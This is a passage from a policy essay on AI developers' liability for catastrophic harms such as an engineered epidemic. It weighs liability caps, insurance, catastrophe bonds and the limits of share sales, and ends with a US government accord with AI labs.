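Neither asking for a limit nor refusing one proves whether a developer expects a catastrophe. If the example developer rejected every cap and safe harbor and accepted strict liability for all the harm its models caused, victims of the epidemic would still receive only $100 billion of the $2 trillion.

Turning down a limit can show that a developer has some confidence it won't cause a smaller disaster. If the developer could have had a cap of $15 billion, refusing it would expose another $85 billion of its money. The expected cost of refusing would be $850 million a year if the epidemic had a 1 percent annual chance of happening, but only $850,000 if the chance were 0.001 percent. A developer that thought the epidemic unlikely would therefore expect to lose less by refusing. But the cost would be the same whether the epidemic did $200 billion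 of damage or $20 trillion, and refusing a cap would cost the developer nothing in the case of extinction.

A developer might also accept full liability for other reasons. It might want to impress customers and regulators before selling shares, or hope that smaller rivals would struggle to buy compulsory insurance. Its executives might not have thought much about a loss that would bankrupt the company anyway.

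If Anthropic caused an epidemic, it could not sell enough new shares to compensate the victims. Axios reported that the company's share sale could value it at $2 trillion, the same amount as the epidemic loss. But that value depends on the future profits investors expect, and they would expect far lower profits after the epidemic.

A promise to accept liability would mean more if the developer set money aside to honor it. The developer could buy as much insurance as possible, issue catastrophe bonds, or put cash into a trust that its other creditors could not reach. It could also agree not to release its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets, since a parent company does not usually have to pay a subsidiary's debts. For losses beyond its means, it could pay the government a fee in advance. A developer that took these steps would acknowledge the risk more seriously than one that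 merely opposed a cap.

Bessent's policy leaves the same gap. He said the government could not absolve the labs by taking responsibility itself, and that they could slow down whenever they wanted. Eight days after Bessent's CNBC interview, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms of the resulting accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," although Amodei notes that it also encouraged steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators. If Congress followed Bessent's advice and the epidemic happened, the developer could be legally responsible for all the damage, but the public would still bear $1.9 trillion of it.
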